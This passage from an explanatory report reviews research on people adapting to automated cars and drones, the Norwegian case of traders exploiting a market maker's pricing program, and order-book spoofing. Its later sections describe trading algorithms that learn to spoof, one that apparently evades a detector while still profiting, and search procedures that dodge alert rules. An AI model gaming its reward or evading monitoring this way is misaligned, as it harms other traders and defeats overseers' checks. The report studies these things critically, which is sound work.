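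*Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested how drivers respond to an automated car's driving separately from how they respond to knowing it is automated. The ten drivers followed the automated car much as they followed a human driver when they could not tell the difference. When they could tell, those who trusted the technology followed more closely, sceptics left more distance, and others did not change. *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* describes a simulator experiment that varied the lead vehicle's appearance and driving style independently. Overall, drivers stayed closer to automated vehicles, both when moving and when stopped in a queue.

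The split Zhao and colleagues found is a problem for a behaviour model with a single set of parameters. An average headway describes neither the believers nor the sceptics, and the average will change if experience moves drivers from one group to the other.

### Yielding, responsive and unyielding cars

Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, studied the opposite case, in which the car's behaviour changes. They analysed data from 50 New York drivers who met an automated car at a four-way intersection with yield signs in a virtual-reality simulator. The automated car matched the participant's speed so that both arrived at about the same time. It always yielded in some trials, never yielded in others, and in the rest a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers controlled when it went.

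The trial counts in the paper give the following shares of encounters in which the person went first:

| Automated car | Car had right of way | Person had right of way | Right of way unclear | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 72% | 81% | 73% | 76% of 199 |
| Responsive | 45% | 69% | 60% | 58% of 200 |
| Never yields | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% of 195 |

Much of this follows from the design, since a car that never yields will nearly always go first. The more informative result is that right of way mattered less with the car that always yielded than with the responsive car. When people had priority, they went first 24 percentage points more often with the responsive car, but only 9 points more often with the car that always yielded. People went ahead of the always-yielding car in 72% of the trials in which it had priority, though they still let it go first in about a quarter of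 all trials.

Broaddus and colleagues wanted to predict how hard a driver would accelerate or brake. They used a *response map*, a rule that gives a person's action as a function of what both vehicles have been doing. Theirs is linear:

u = w_h · x_h + w_a · x_a + b

Here u is the driver's acceleration or braking on a scale from −1 to 1, and x_h and x_a are the positions of the two vehicles over a three-second window that ends half a second earlier, to allow for the driver's reaction time. The weights w_h and w_a and the constant b come from a regression. A response map describes what people did, without assuming that they were even slightly rational.

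The fitted maps differ between the three cars. At the intersection with unclear right of way, drivers facing the yielding car accelerated early, when drivers facing the other two held back. As in the crosswalk example, a model fitted to encounters with one kind of car would mispredict how people treat another.

Broaddus and colleagues consider the maps accurate because their mean squared errors were all below 1, out of a possible 4. That threshold is easy to meet, since a model that always predicted neither braking nor acceleration would also have an error of at most 1. They did not examine whether drivers changed during the trials, so the maps are also fixed models, although each type of car has its own.

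A car that people find hard to interpret can have the opposite effect from one that yields. For *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) had 20 drivers merge onto a simulated highway in pairs. In half of each driver's 40 trials, the other vehicle was automated. The researchers did not tell the drivers this, but gave each vehicle its own colour.

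Thirteen participants noticed that vehicles of different colours drove differently, and some described the automated ones as aggressive or unpredictable. Seven of the 13 said they became more cautious, for example by keeping a larger distance, and five said they took the initiative. One of those five used the colour as a warning and overtook the automated car early to avoid being affected by its changes of speed. Participants also spent longer looking at the automated car. Collisions occurred in 3% of trials with the automated car and 1% of trials with another person, but this difference was not statistically significant.

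### Assertive cars and drivers who adapt

In 2025, Waymo moved to a driving style it describes as "confidently assertive". If people respond to what the car does, as they did in the New York experiment, some should now wait for it more often. The cut-in recordings predate the change, so they can't show whether this has happened. Comparing cut-ins from before and after the change would be a good test.

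Experiments by Sagheb and colleagues suggest that the benefit may wear off. The team began with a car that used an established game-theoretic method to make people slow down. The method added points for reducing the other driver's speed and subtracted 10 for a collision. It treated every encounter as a new Stackelberg game, with the car as the leader and the driver as a perfectly rational follower. It modelled the driver's score using progress along the road, staying on the road and a penalty of 100 for a collision. Participants could see their score on the screen throughout.

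Each participant met the automated car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter and chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. The 10 in-person participants drove with a steering wheel and pedals. They had first practised without the automated car until they reached expert-level scores, so any later improvement is less likely to have come from better driving.

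At first, people often yielded to the car. By the last encounters, online participants chose to pass significantly more often than at the start (p < 0.001), and in-person participants, who were at the wheel, got significantly further along the road. The exception was the online roundabout, where people had rarely yielded from the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way. Online participants learned to ignore the car, while in-person participants learned to anticipate and avoid it.

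The car's model could be right about what people wanted and still fail, because it had no place for what they learned.

Sagheb and colleagues replace it with a model of a driver who changes:

- a = π(s, z)
- z′ = g_short(s, a_R, a, z, φ)
- φ′ = g_long(s, a_R, a, φ)

The driver's action a depends on the vehicles' positions s and on the driver's current strategy z, such as defensive or aggressive driving. After the automated car's action a_R, the strategy changes to z′ according to a set of rules φ, such as "slow down if the car merges, otherwise speed up". The rules can also change to φ′ when the car has merged in front of the driver too many times. Earlier methods either leave out z and φ or treat φ as constant.

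The car can observe the positions but not z or φ. It keeps a probability distribution over them and updates it after each of the driver's actions. It chooses its own action based on the immediate result, what the action will reveal about the driver, and how it will affect the driver's later behaviour. For instance, it may not merge now because one more merge would make the driver aggressive. The exact calculation usually takes too much computation, so the researchers used a program that samples possible futures.

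They first tested this on simulated drivers who began as followers but started acting first once the car had merged in front of them in more than three of the last six encounters. After a crash, the drivers went back to following. Over 100 encounters, the new car had fewer collisions than the old one and held the drivers back more. But this was an easy test, because the new car's planner already allowed for drivers who switch between these two roles.

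In the experiment with 11 participants, each person walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while a drone flew across their path. If the person insisted on going first, the drone had to back away. One version of the drone used the old method and always yielded at the same distance. The other used a simplified form of the new model, with a bonus for keeping the person uncertain about the drone's goal. In practice, it switched at random between yielding early and late. Each participant encountered each version 25 times.

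The predictable drone spent significantly more time backing away than the unpredictable one (p < 0.001). It also backed away longer in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.09). The experiment gives good evidence that people yield more to a drone they can't predict, but only weak evidence that they learned to push the predictable one.

In the experiment, 20 participants each drove a simulated car 60 times alongside each of three automated cars, half the time on a highway and half at an intersection. The first automated car used the old method, the second added random noise to it, and the third used the full model of a changing driver. At first, all three slowed participants down or made them yield. Participants found ways around the first two cars. They made less progress with the third in both settings, and it still crossed the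 intersection ahead of them at the end.

Noise alone did not have this effect, so the car's advantage did not come only from moving erratically. Participants found the full model harder to predict than the other two versions and felt they had to change their own driving more. At the intersection, it had fewer collisions than either alternative, but on the highway it had about as many as the noisy version.

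A car on a public road probably should not be hard to predict. Drivers and pedestrians avoid accidents partly by anticipating what others will do, and the people who became cautious in the merging experiment were responding to a car they could not predict. Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether automated cars should vary their behaviour slightly to prevent exploitation, provided that this does not affect collision avoidance. The drone's method meets that condition only if its late yielding is still early enough to be safe.

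The model also depends on repeated contact, as the punishment on the one-lane bridge did. Sagheb and colleagues tested the method only with one machine and one person who met dozens of times in a row, and they leave open how it would work with several people at once. On a real street, a person may already have learned what to expect from other cars in the same fleet, and this car would have no data on those encounters.

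## The traders who worked out a market maker's pricing rule

A share trader can deal with the same program many times in an hour and see each response within seconds. In the winter of 2007–08, two Norwegian day traders who did not know each other noticed that a program on the Oslo stock exchange moved its prices after every trade, however small. Both found they could buy shares from it, push its prices up with a few tiny purchases and sell the shares back at a profit. Prosecutors charged them with market manipulation. The case ended in Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett), whose judgment, *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), explains how the scheme worked and why the traders went free.

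### How a market maker's quotes work

The program belonged to Timber Hill, a unit of the American firm Interactive Brokers, and acted as a market maker. It kept offers to buy and sell in the *order book*, the public list of offers waiting on an exchange, for most of the trading day. A market maker's buying price is its *bid*, its higher selling price is its *ask*, and the difference between them is the *spread*.

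The spread has to cover what the market maker loses to better-informed traders. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 90 or 110, and one trader in ten knows which. Those traders buy if it is worth 110 and sell if it is worth 90, while everyone else buys or sells at random. When somebody buys a share, the chance that it is worth 110 rises from 50% to 55%, so on average it is worth 101. The same reasoning gives 99 when somebody sells. A market maker with a bid of 99 and an ask of 101 would therefore break even, and needs a slightly wider spread to make a profit. After a purchase, its break-even bid rises to 100 and its ask to about 102, because the purchase is evidence that the share is worth more.

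Nobody can profit by trading to move these prices. A trader who buys at 101 and immediately sells at 100 loses 1, and one who buys several times before selling loses more. But in this example every trade is for a single share. When traders can choose how many shares to trade, the market maker also needs a rule for how much more to raise its prices after a purchase of 1,000 shares than after a purchase of 10.

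### Buying, pushing and selling back

The two traders watched the orders and trades of Timber Hill's program and discovered that it had no such rule. According to Information Age, one of them, Svend Egil Larsen, told a Norwegian newspaper that a few trades against the program were enough to work it out.

The judgment divides the scheme into three phases. In the first, the trader bought a fairly large block of shares at Timber Hill's ask. The program raised its bid and ask, and the trader learned from the trade confirmation who the seller was. In the second phase, the trader bought a few shares at the new ask, fewer than the program was offering. The program withdrew the rest of its offer and posted higher prices, and the trader bought a few more. The trader repeated this until the bid was high enough to make selling profitable. In the third phase, the trader sold everything back to the program.

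Suppose the program bids 100 and asks 101. It raises both prices by 1 after any purchase and lowers both by 1 after any sale.

| Trade | Price per share | Bid and ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 shares | 101 | 101 and 102 |
| Buy 10 shares | 102 | 102 and 103 |
| Buy 10 shares | 103 | 103 and 104 |
| Buy 10 shares | 104 | 104 and 105 |
| Buy 10 shares | 105 | 105 and 106 |
| Buy 10 shares | 106 | 106 and 107 |
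| Sell 1,000 shares | 106 | 105 and 106 |

The trader makes 5,000 on the block of 1,000 shares and still has 50 shares, which cost 5,200. If the program buys those too, at 105, the total profit is 5,050. If they sell for only the original bid of 100, the total is 4,800. The large purchase alone would have raised the bid to 101, just enough for the trader to break even. Each small purchase then adds 1,000 to the block's sale price and loses the trader at most 60.

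The program assumes that a tiny purchase carries as much information as a large one. If the trader bought 1,000 shares every time, the scheme would earn nothing, because the 6,000 shares would cost 621,000 and sell for the same amount as the bid fell back. If the program instead raised its prices by 1 for every 1,000 shares, the five small purchases would raise the bid by only 0.05 in total, and the trader would lose about 49 overall.

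The assumption may fit ordinary trading better than it seems to. Investors who want a large holding often buy it in small pieces to avoid driving up the price, so a small purchase can be the first sign of a big buyer. That sign becomes unreliable once somebody buys ten shares just to see the price rise.

Larsen and the other trader, Peder Veiby, also ran the scheme in reverse, selling a block, pushing the price down with small sales and buying the block back. The scheme worked because they chose shares that few people traded (Hafslund B, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell B). In a busier market, other people's orders would have disturbed the prices. For the same reason they had to be quick, and they often finished the sequence within a few minutes. They still lost money on some attempts.

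One trader faced 42 counts, with a total gain of 243,000 kroner, and the other faced 30, with a total gain of 156,442 kroner. These gains average between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner per count, before brokerage fees. The trading repeatedly set off alarms in the exchange's surveillance system, and on 14 March 2008 the price of Odfjell B swung so much that the exchange suspended trading in it. In *Robotsaken*, a talk that gives the exchange's view of the case, Kjøde (2010) reports that the exchange examined well over 100 incidents. Only three member firms took part in all of them, and in most cases these firms accounted for 80 to 90% of the volume.

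### Why the conduct fell within the ban

Oslo District Court convicted both men in October 2010. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. In the passages Kjøde quotes, the court stressed that the charge was misleading the market through trades with Timber Hill, not misleading Timber Hill itself. An appeal court acquitted them in October 2011, and the prosecution took the case to the Supreme Court.

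The Norwegian law, which implemented a 2003 European directive, prohibited any trade likely to give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and any trade that "secures" a price at an abnormal or artificial level. All five Supreme Court judges found that the traders' conduct fit both descriptions.

Judge Webster, who wrote the leading opinion, considered whether the trades sent misleading signals and acknowledged that many people legally buy shares only to profit from short-term swings. But in the second phase, the traders created the swing themselves. Expert witnesses argued that a rational observer would see through the pattern, because a genuine buyer would have taken all the shares on offer at the lower price before paying more. Webster thought seeing through it took a trained eye, partly because other traders could see that the orders came through the same broker but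 not that one person was behind them. It also made no difference that the trades were real and could lose money.

Webster reasoned that these prices were artificial because they resulted from triggering an automatic response rather than from ordinary supply and demand. The appeal court had held that an artificial price must last for some time before anyone has "secured" it. The Supreme Court rejected this because the European Court of Justice had required no minimum duration in a judgment of July 2011. In that case, a trader had pushed a price down to 73 euros for one second and bought 4,350 shares. The price soon settled at 80.15 euros, giving a gain of nearly 10%. The defence also argued that securing a price takes financial strength, but Webster answered that the traders had enough to set an artificial price and profit from it.

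### Why the majority acquitted

The law made an exception for traders who could show a legitimate reason and whose conduct matched a market practice accepted by Finanstilsynet, Norway's financial regulator. Finanstilsynet had not accepted this practice, so the majority relied on a general principle of Norwegian criminal law, an unwritten exception for conduct that the words of a statute cover but the legislature did not mean to punish. Webster gave the example of an investor who hides a large interest in a share by placing small orders. Strictly speaking, this misleads the market about demand, but nobody would prosecute it.

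It counted against the traders that they clearly meant to move the price, had no respectable purpose for doing so, and reversed the movement within minutes, which the regulations listed as a sign of manipulation. In their favour, the experts and many people in the market considered the conduct generally acceptable. The traders had also acted openly, given no false information and helped remove an inefficiency, since Timber Hill stopped adjusting its prices this way. They were small traders who could do little damage to the market. Webster concluded, with some doubt, that they should be acquitted, and two of the other four judges agreed.

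Part of this reasoning is hard to reconcile with the finding that the trades were misleading. Webster had held that the activity could make other traders believe there was special interest in the shares. She then counted it in the traders' favour that they mostly bought less than the full amount on offer, which gave others no signal that the price was too low. Judge Tønder, who wrote the dissent, saw no reason why buying less than the full amount should make the scheme lawful.

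### Who should pay for a predictable machine

Norway's Supreme Court split over whether the program's weakness was Timber Hill's business risk or the market's problem. Webster argued that a firm may sensibly choose a simple program and accept that people who work it out will sometimes profit, because a better program could cost more than the firm loses to them. She was reluctant to threaten other investors with punishment for adapting to a pattern that a large firm had programmed in advance. The defence went further and argued that the traders had helped the market by removing an inefficient participant.

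Tønder, joined by one other judge, denied that the program was just another bad trader. A person trading this way would soon notice the losses and stop, but the program continued for months because the people responsible for it did not notice the fault. Each time, the traders created a false price that anyone in the market might rely on. If they had wanted to expose the weakness, they could have reported it to Finanstilsynet and asked whether they were allowed to keep using it. Tønder also mentioned that the head of derivatives at DnB NOR Markets had contacted the exchange several times, and that swings in one of the shares had affected the bank's derivatives.

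Kjøde asked whether a firm that lets a machine trade has a duty of care. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Timber Hill, but Kjøde suggested that the exchange's own rules for members might apply.

The majority's argument is persuasive about Timber Hill's own losses. Timber Hill was the other party to nearly all the trades, so it was best placed to notice the losses and could end them by changing its program. Punishing the traders would have given it less reason to make that change. The argument is weaker for third parties, who could not fix the program and had no reason to know about it. But nobody showed that anyone except Timber Hill had lost money, and the total at stake was about 400,000 kroner.

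It also matters whether a trader finds a bad price or causes one. In an interview reprinted in AmCham Norway's *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*, Larsen described buying shares cheaply after UBS forgot to set a lower limit on one of its algorithms. The bank phoned to ask him to reverse the trade, and he refused. He had accepted a price the algorithm offered, whereas with Timber Hill he had first made the machine change its price.

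### The scheme under later European rules

The European Union has since replaced the directive with the Market Abuse Regulation, which also applies as Norwegian law. Knudsen (2012), who had prosecuted the case, gave a talk titled *Robotsaken* a month after the judgment. In it, Knudsen asked whether people were now free to manipulate the market when the other party was a robot, and pointed to the coming regulation.

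According to an official report quoted in Finanstilsynet's *Vedtak om ileggelse av overtredelsesgebyr markedsmanipulasjon*, the regulation largely keeps the old definition of manipulation, which depends on a trade's effect, not its intention. The written exception still requires both a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. The new wording would therefore almost certainly cover the Timber Hill scheme, as the old wording did. It is less clear whether a court would again rely on an unwritten reservation. Tønder had argued that Norway should apply any such reservation cautiously because the directive was meant to create common rules across Europe, and that argument is at least as strong under the regulation.

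Finanstilsynet later penalised a trader, in *Vedtak om overtredelsesgebyr*, who had moved other participants' prices, often those set by an algorithm, by placing orders and then cancelling them. It held that the 2012 acquittal did not help him, because Larsen and Veiby had made real trades, the rules had since become broader and more precise, and the market did not generally accept what he had done.

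Making real trades is not a safe defence either. Finansdepartementet (2025), the Norwegian finance ministry, upheld a 100,000-kroner penalty against a shareholder who made 196 tiny purchases of one company's shares in 2023. According to Finanstilsynet's figures, he paid 7,644 kroner in brokerage for shares worth 6,090 kroner. About 75 of the purchases raised the price by more than 3%. The ministry concluded that he had no real wish to buy the shares, so the purchases were likely to give misleading signals. The small purchases in the second phase of the Timber Hill scheme had the same defect because their main purpose was to change the program's prices.

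The shareholder was not exploiting a machine, however, so the ministry did not have to decide whether a market maker should bear the losses its own program causes. The ministry also imposed an administrative penalty, whereas the Supreme Court was deciding whether to punish the traders as criminals. A trader who repeated the scheme in Norway today would probably have to pay an administrative penalty, but a criminal conviction is less certain.

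## Fake orders aimed at traders that read the order book

The Oslo traders had to buy shares to move Timber Hill's prices, because its program responded to trades. Many trading programs also respond to orders still waiting in the order book. Anyone can place such an order and cancel it a moment later, paying nothing unless somebody trades with it first. *Spoofing* means placing an order intending to cancel it, usually to make others believe that demand or supply is larger than it is.

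### What programs infer from waiting orders

If buyers are waiting for far more shares than sellers are offering, the sellers' offers will probably run out first and the price will rise. Programs often summarise this with the *order-book imbalance*:

I = (buy volume − sell volume) / (buy volume + sell volume)

Order book imbalance runs from −1, when almost all the waiting orders are to sell, to 1, when almost all are to buy. Some programs count only the orders at the best bid and ask, while others include several price levels.

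Imbalance does carry information. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas measured how often traders on the Nasdaq exchange bought at the best available price in April 2023. For Apple, they did so 0.525 times a second when the imbalance was above 1/3, but only 0.06 times a second when it was below −1/3. The pattern was the same for the other five stocks in the paper's tables. However, the purchases were smaller when the book was buy-heavy. Cartea and colleagues multiply frequency by average size, and by that measure traders bought more shares in a buy-heavy book for four of the six companies, but fewer for Microsoft and Tesla.

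In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) fitted a line predicting price changes from imbalance, using one day of Nasdaq data from 2012. For Microsoft shares, which usually had a one-cent spread, each unit of imbalance predicted a rise of 0.24 cents over the next second and about one cent over ten seconds.

Suppose the best price levels hold orders to buy 10,000 shares and orders to sell 10,000. The imbalance is 0, so a program using this line predicts no change. Somebody then adds a false order to buy 20,000 shares. The imbalance rises to (30,000 − 10,000) / 40,000 = 0.5, and the program now predicts a rise of half a cent over ten seconds, although nobody wants more shares than before. A second false order of the same size has less effect, raising the imbalance only to 0.67.

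The program assumes that people who place orders want them filled. The fitted line describes only what usually followed an imbalance in the order book, so it does not show how far a fake order would move the price.

### How a spoofer saves money

In an example from *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (Tao, Day and colleagues, 2020), a trader wants two shares, and sellers are offering one at 10 and one at 11. Buying both now costs 21. Waiting costs 19 if all prices fall by 1 and 23 if they rise by 1. When both moves are equally likely, waiting costs 21 on average, so the trader gains nothing by waiting.

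The trader can also place a false order to sell while waiting. If p is the chance of a rise once others have seen that order, and q is the chance that somebody buys from it before the trader can cancel, the average cost is

(1 − p)·19 + p·23 + q

The last term is there because a trader who sells a share by accident must buy a replacement at a price 1 higher. If the false order lowers p from 50% to 40%, the average cost is 20.6 + q, which is less than 21 as long as q is below 40%. Spoofing therefore works only if other traders trust the order book, because if nobody responds to the false order, p stays at 50% and the trader has taken a risk for no gain.

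In their full model, Tao and colleagues find that spoofing is most attractive when the spoofer has a lot to buy or sell, when the book is evenly balanced, and when the false order sits some way behind the best price, where it is less likely to trade. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) also describe *layering*, in which a trader places a relatively large number of orders on one side of the book.

### Traders who stop reading the book

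Spoofing exploits traders' trust in the order book, so one would expect them to stop trusting it. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) used simulated markets to test how far they would. Each market had 28 or 65 traders, who had their own reasons for holding a share and received noisy information about its value. They could choose among 11 strategies, seven of which set a price from the trader's own information. Traders using the other four also learned from recent orders. They used past orders that had traded or failed to estimate the chance that an order would succeed at each price, then picked the price with the highest expected gain.

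Traders that read the order book interpret a large unfilled buy order as many failed bids and conclude that they have to bid higher.

Wang and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria in 18 markets without a spoofer, and in 16 of them they found an equilibrium in which at least some traders read the order book. These traders usually made the market work better for everyone. In a small market with a fairly steady share value, traders' total gains were about 8% higher than when everyone had to ignore the book.

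The researchers then added a spoofer that kept a false order for 200 shares just below the best bid. Without that order, an average of 12 or 30 shares were waiting on each side, depending on the market. The spoofer raised prices in every market that had readers. In the small markets, the readers as a group lost an average of 184 points and the other traders gained 19, out of total gains of roughly 18,000. A spoofer that also bought and resold a single share earned 206.1 points, compared with 201.8 for the same trades without the false order.

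The price rose less in the markets with 65 traders, where the book contained more genuine orders. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) likewise found in simulations that spoofing was much less profitable, and less harmful to others, in highly liquid markets.

When Wang and colleagues let the traders choose their strategies again with the spoofer present, fewer traders usually chose to read the book, but most markets kept some readers. In one small market, the proportion of readers fell from 100% to 91% and total gains fell by just under 1%. In a larger market with big swings in the stock's value, the roughly one third of traders who had read the book all stopped, and total gains fell by about 5%. So spoofing can do more damage by driving traders away from the book than by misleading those who still read it.

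The model is favourable to the spoofer in one respect, because the spoofer can cancel and replace its order before anyone else acts, which makes q in the formula above zero.

### Hiding or ignoring part of the book

An exchange can make spoofing harder by showing traders less of the order book. Wang and colleagues tested a rule that hides the best one, two or four price levels on each side, so a spoofer has to place its order further from the current price for anyone to see it. In a market with a steady share value, hiding one level removed the incentive to spoof and recovered about a third of the other traders' losses from spoofing. The rest of the loss remained because honest traders who read the order book now had less information.

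When the share's value swung widely, hiding four levels of the order book made all traders stop reading it, and total gains were about 5% lower than with an open book and spoofing. An exchange would need to know which kind of market it runs before adopting such a rule. A spoofer can also place small test orders to find the hidden prices, but in the simulations the effort and the risk of accidental trades outweighed the gain.

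The Korea Exchange tried a version of this. Until the end of 2001, it published the total volume of waiting orders on each side of the book and the volume at each of the best five price levels. Tao and colleagues report that it stopped publishing the totals to deter spoofing, but extended the detailed figures to ten levels. A false order far from the current price no longer affected a published number, while traders could see more of the orders that were likely to matter.

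Traders can also protect themselves without help from the exchange. Spoofers usually place their orders just behind the best price, and simulated traders who read the order book did nearly as well when they ignored one of the levels behind it, because they got most of their information from the best bid and ask. In a second variant, traders read the whole book but shifted their own prices by a random amount, which improved their results with or without a spoofer. Neither change hurts honest traders much, which makes these the most attractive of the defences. However, a spoofer who works out which level traders ignore can move the fake order to another one.

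### Ten readers and a thousand others

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) simulates a market in which only 10 traders use order-book imbalance. Another 500 compare the price with their own estimate of the share's value, and 500 more place random orders around such an estimate. Byrd added one experimental trader with a faster connection to the exchange than any of the others. The table shows average daily profit per trader, in dollars, for four versions of the experimental trader.

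| | Honest rules | Spoofing rules | Free learner | Guided learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental trader | 517 | 48,627 | 61,764 | 21,871 |
| Nine book readers | −1,654 | −158,853 | −756,587 | −83,964 |
| Fastest book reader | 1,985 | −14,827 | −214,718 | −12,070 |
| 500 value traders | −30 | 531 | 3,413 | 227 |
| 500 random traders | 55 | 2,261 | 10,510 | 1,263 |

The ten readers together lost about $1.44 million a day against the trader with spoofing rules. The spoofer received only about 3% of this, and nearly all the rest went to the thousand traders who ignored the book. Those traders probably gained by selling to readers who were overpaying and buying from them when the price fell back. Byrd suggests that they gained because the readers could no longer exploit them, but that can't be the main reason, since most of the readers were losing money even before the spoofing began.

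Among the programs that read the order book, the fastest lost much less than the others. A program can partly protect itself by reacting before the false order disappears, but only one program can be the fastest.

### Algorithms that learn to spoof

Byrd wrote the spoofing rules by hand, but also tested whether a program would find them without help. The learner in the third column could buy immediately, place or refresh a buy order slightly below the market price, cancel its orders, sell its shares or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each request to the exchange. It learned by trial and error over ten simulated days, and Byrd then measured its profits over ten more.

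Byrd's trading agent learned to buy, place large orders that lifted the price, and sell. Its average profit ranged from about $24,000 to $121,000 a day, depending on the size of its waiting orders. An agent that could not place or cancel such orders made about $400. The agent that could spoof also suffered occasional disastrous losses, probably on days when somebody traded against its false orders. Byrd had designed the set of actions to make spoofing possible, though no single action was improper on its own.

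Cartea and colleagues proved a more general result. They modelled a market maker whose algorithm is rewarded for profit and penalised for holding or owing too many shares. The algorithm takes as input its own holdings and whether the book is buy-heavy, sell-heavy or neutral. If the order book meets certain conditions and the penalty lies in a certain range, any algorithm that finds the best strategy in this setting will spoof. All the Nasdaq shares they examined met the order book conditions.

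A market maker with too many shares can place a large buy order to attract buyers, then sell to them sooner. The market maker's algorithm spoofs more when the penalty for holding shares is small, because an accidental purchase then matters less. It spoofs less when the spread is narrow. Sometimes it even benefits if the large order trades, because it can quickly resell the shares to the buyers the order attracted. When two market makers' algorithms learned at the same time, they learned to exploit each other's false orders instead of interfering with each other.

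This model takes the other traders' reactions from market data and keeps them fixed. It therefore leaves out the adaptation that Wang and colleagues studied. If the victims also learned, the model would overstate how long an algorithm could profit.

Byrd tried to prevent spoofing by training a detector on sequences of 20 actions. The detector made 37 errors on about 520,000 test sequences. One version of the guided learner received less reward whenever the detector gave its recent actions a high score. The version in the table instead became less likely to choose actions that would raise the score. Its detector score averaged 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Byrd concludes that it remained profitable without learning to spoof.

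The table gives reason to doubt this. The guided learner still earned about 40 times as much as the honest trader, and most of the traders that read the order book lost about 50 times as much as they did against honest rules. The learner may have found a way to mislead them that the detector had never seen. Byrd acknowledges that the method can only suppress behaviour the detector recognises.

### A ban that depends on intent

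The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made spoofing illegal in the United States, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". According to Tao and colleagues, each count can bring a penalty of up to $1 million and ten years in prison. They report that the trading firm Tower Research Capital agreed in 2019 to pay about $60 million over spoofing allegations, and that JPMorgan settled for about $920 million in 2020. Byrd counts 16 spoofing cases brought and resolved in 2020 by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets.

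A cancellation alone is very weak evidence that an order was fake. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which traders cancelled 95% of their waiting orders on Nasdaq, and half of all orders lasted less than a second. Market makers have to cancel orders because their old prices become wrong whenever the market moves. Some economists have proposed a fee for cancellations, but others object that it would discourage market makers and could slow the recovery from a crash.

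The requirement of intent protects these firms, but it is hard to apply to algorithms that learn to spoof on their own. Under the CFTC's guidance, merely reckless trading does not count as spoofing, and Byrd infers that a firm whose algorithm learned to spoof by accident might not be breaking the law. An order that the algorithm would benefit from having filled, like some in Cartea and colleagues' model, seems even further from the definition of spoofing. The European rules should cover such cases more easily, because under them manipulation depends on a trade's effect. They also require firms to test their algorithms for unintended behaviour.

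### Detectors and the schedules that evade them

Public market data does not show who placed an order, so an outsider cannot link a false order to the trade that profits from it. Tao and colleagues instead propose looking for signs of spoofing by comparing the order book's imbalance just before a purchase or sale with its imbalance afterwards, because a spoofer cancels its false orders once it has traded.

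Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to predict the probability of different price movements from the size of new orders and their distance from the best price. They then used it to calculate how much a spoofer could have expected to gain from real orders on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. By this measure, 31% of large orders could have been used to spoof the market profitably, and these orders tended to sit away from the best price.

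This shows how exposed the market is to spoofing, not how much spoofing takes place. If an exchange investigated every such order, it would have to question the owners of nearly a third of all large orders, many of whom are presumably honest.

Spoofers can also learn to evade a detector. Byrd describes an earlier experiment in which a spoofing program learned to disguise its orders as market making while a detector learned to identify the disguised orders. Nandi and colleagues tested how easily a simple search could evade fixed detection rules. Their simulator raised an alert if, for example, a trader placed a large order within three price steps of the best price, traded on the other side of the book and then cancelled the large order.

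A schedule's gain is the difference in final wealth between a market where prices respond to imbalance and an otherwise identical market where they don't. In a test with a strong price response, a hand-written schedule of six false orders gained 12.06 points per session and set off an alert in all 100 sessions. A program then tried 80 other schedules, penalising those that set off alerts. The best one gained 9.78 points, about 81% as much, and set off no alerts. It placed a large order near the best price, cancelled it, placed another one five steps away and only then traded. When it traded, its only false order was beyond the distance the alert rule covered.

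These schedules still lost money overall, because the gain only partly offset the spread paid on each trade. They also worked less well on real price movements, setting off alerts in 16 of 30 periods when the researchers replayed them on Microsoft's prices from 2012. A new search reduced this to four periods, but the gain fell by about 70%. Even rules that a spoofer can evade may therefore make spoofing less rewarding.

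A detector trained on examples caught all 2,400 sessions in which the schedules from the search had evaded the rules. However, it had trained on schedules of the same type. These all ended with an immediate purchase or sale, while the honest programs waited for others to trade with them, so a spoofer who also waited might escape detection. The detector also raised false alarms in 15 of 100 sessions of a large, honest market maker.

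### Limiting the weight of large orders

A trader that reads the order book can limit the weight it gives to large orders. In the example with Microsoft shares, a program that counted no more than 5,000 shares from any one order would calculate an imbalance of 0.2 instead of 0.5. But it would also underestimate genuine demand from large buyers. The spoofer could also split the false order into four orders of 5,000 shares, which would bring the imbalance back to 0.5, and the program could not detect that one person had placed all four.

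A broker knows which orders belong to which customer and can limit each customer's total. Nandi and colleagues tested limits of one and two times the normal volume at the best price. Across several searches, the looser limit reduced the highest gains they found by about 37 to 44%, and the stricter one by 59 to 67%. These figures assume that prices respond to orders at any distance from the best price. When only orders within three steps of it counted, the looser limit reduced the gain by 0 to 24%.

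Even those estimates may overstate how well the limits work. The researchers also placed false orders in the simulator that Byrd had used, where prices move only because the other traders react. An order six times the normal volume moved the price no further in one second than an order of normal volume. If real markets behave this way, a spoofer can stay under the limit and lose little of the effect. Orders five steps back from the best price barely moved the price in the first second, so a spoofer who wants a quick effect has to put the order where somebody might trade with it.

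The looser limit had almost no effect on a small market maker or on two programs making ordinary purchases. One patient market maker lost 31% of its trading volume, though its profit did not change detectably. The stricter limit kept both larger market makers almost entirely out of the market, and one of the purchasing programs completed 20 percentage points less of its order. Tao and colleagues point out that spoofers can also spread their orders over several brokers, so the limit may restrict honest customers more than spoofers.

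### Trading agents built on language models

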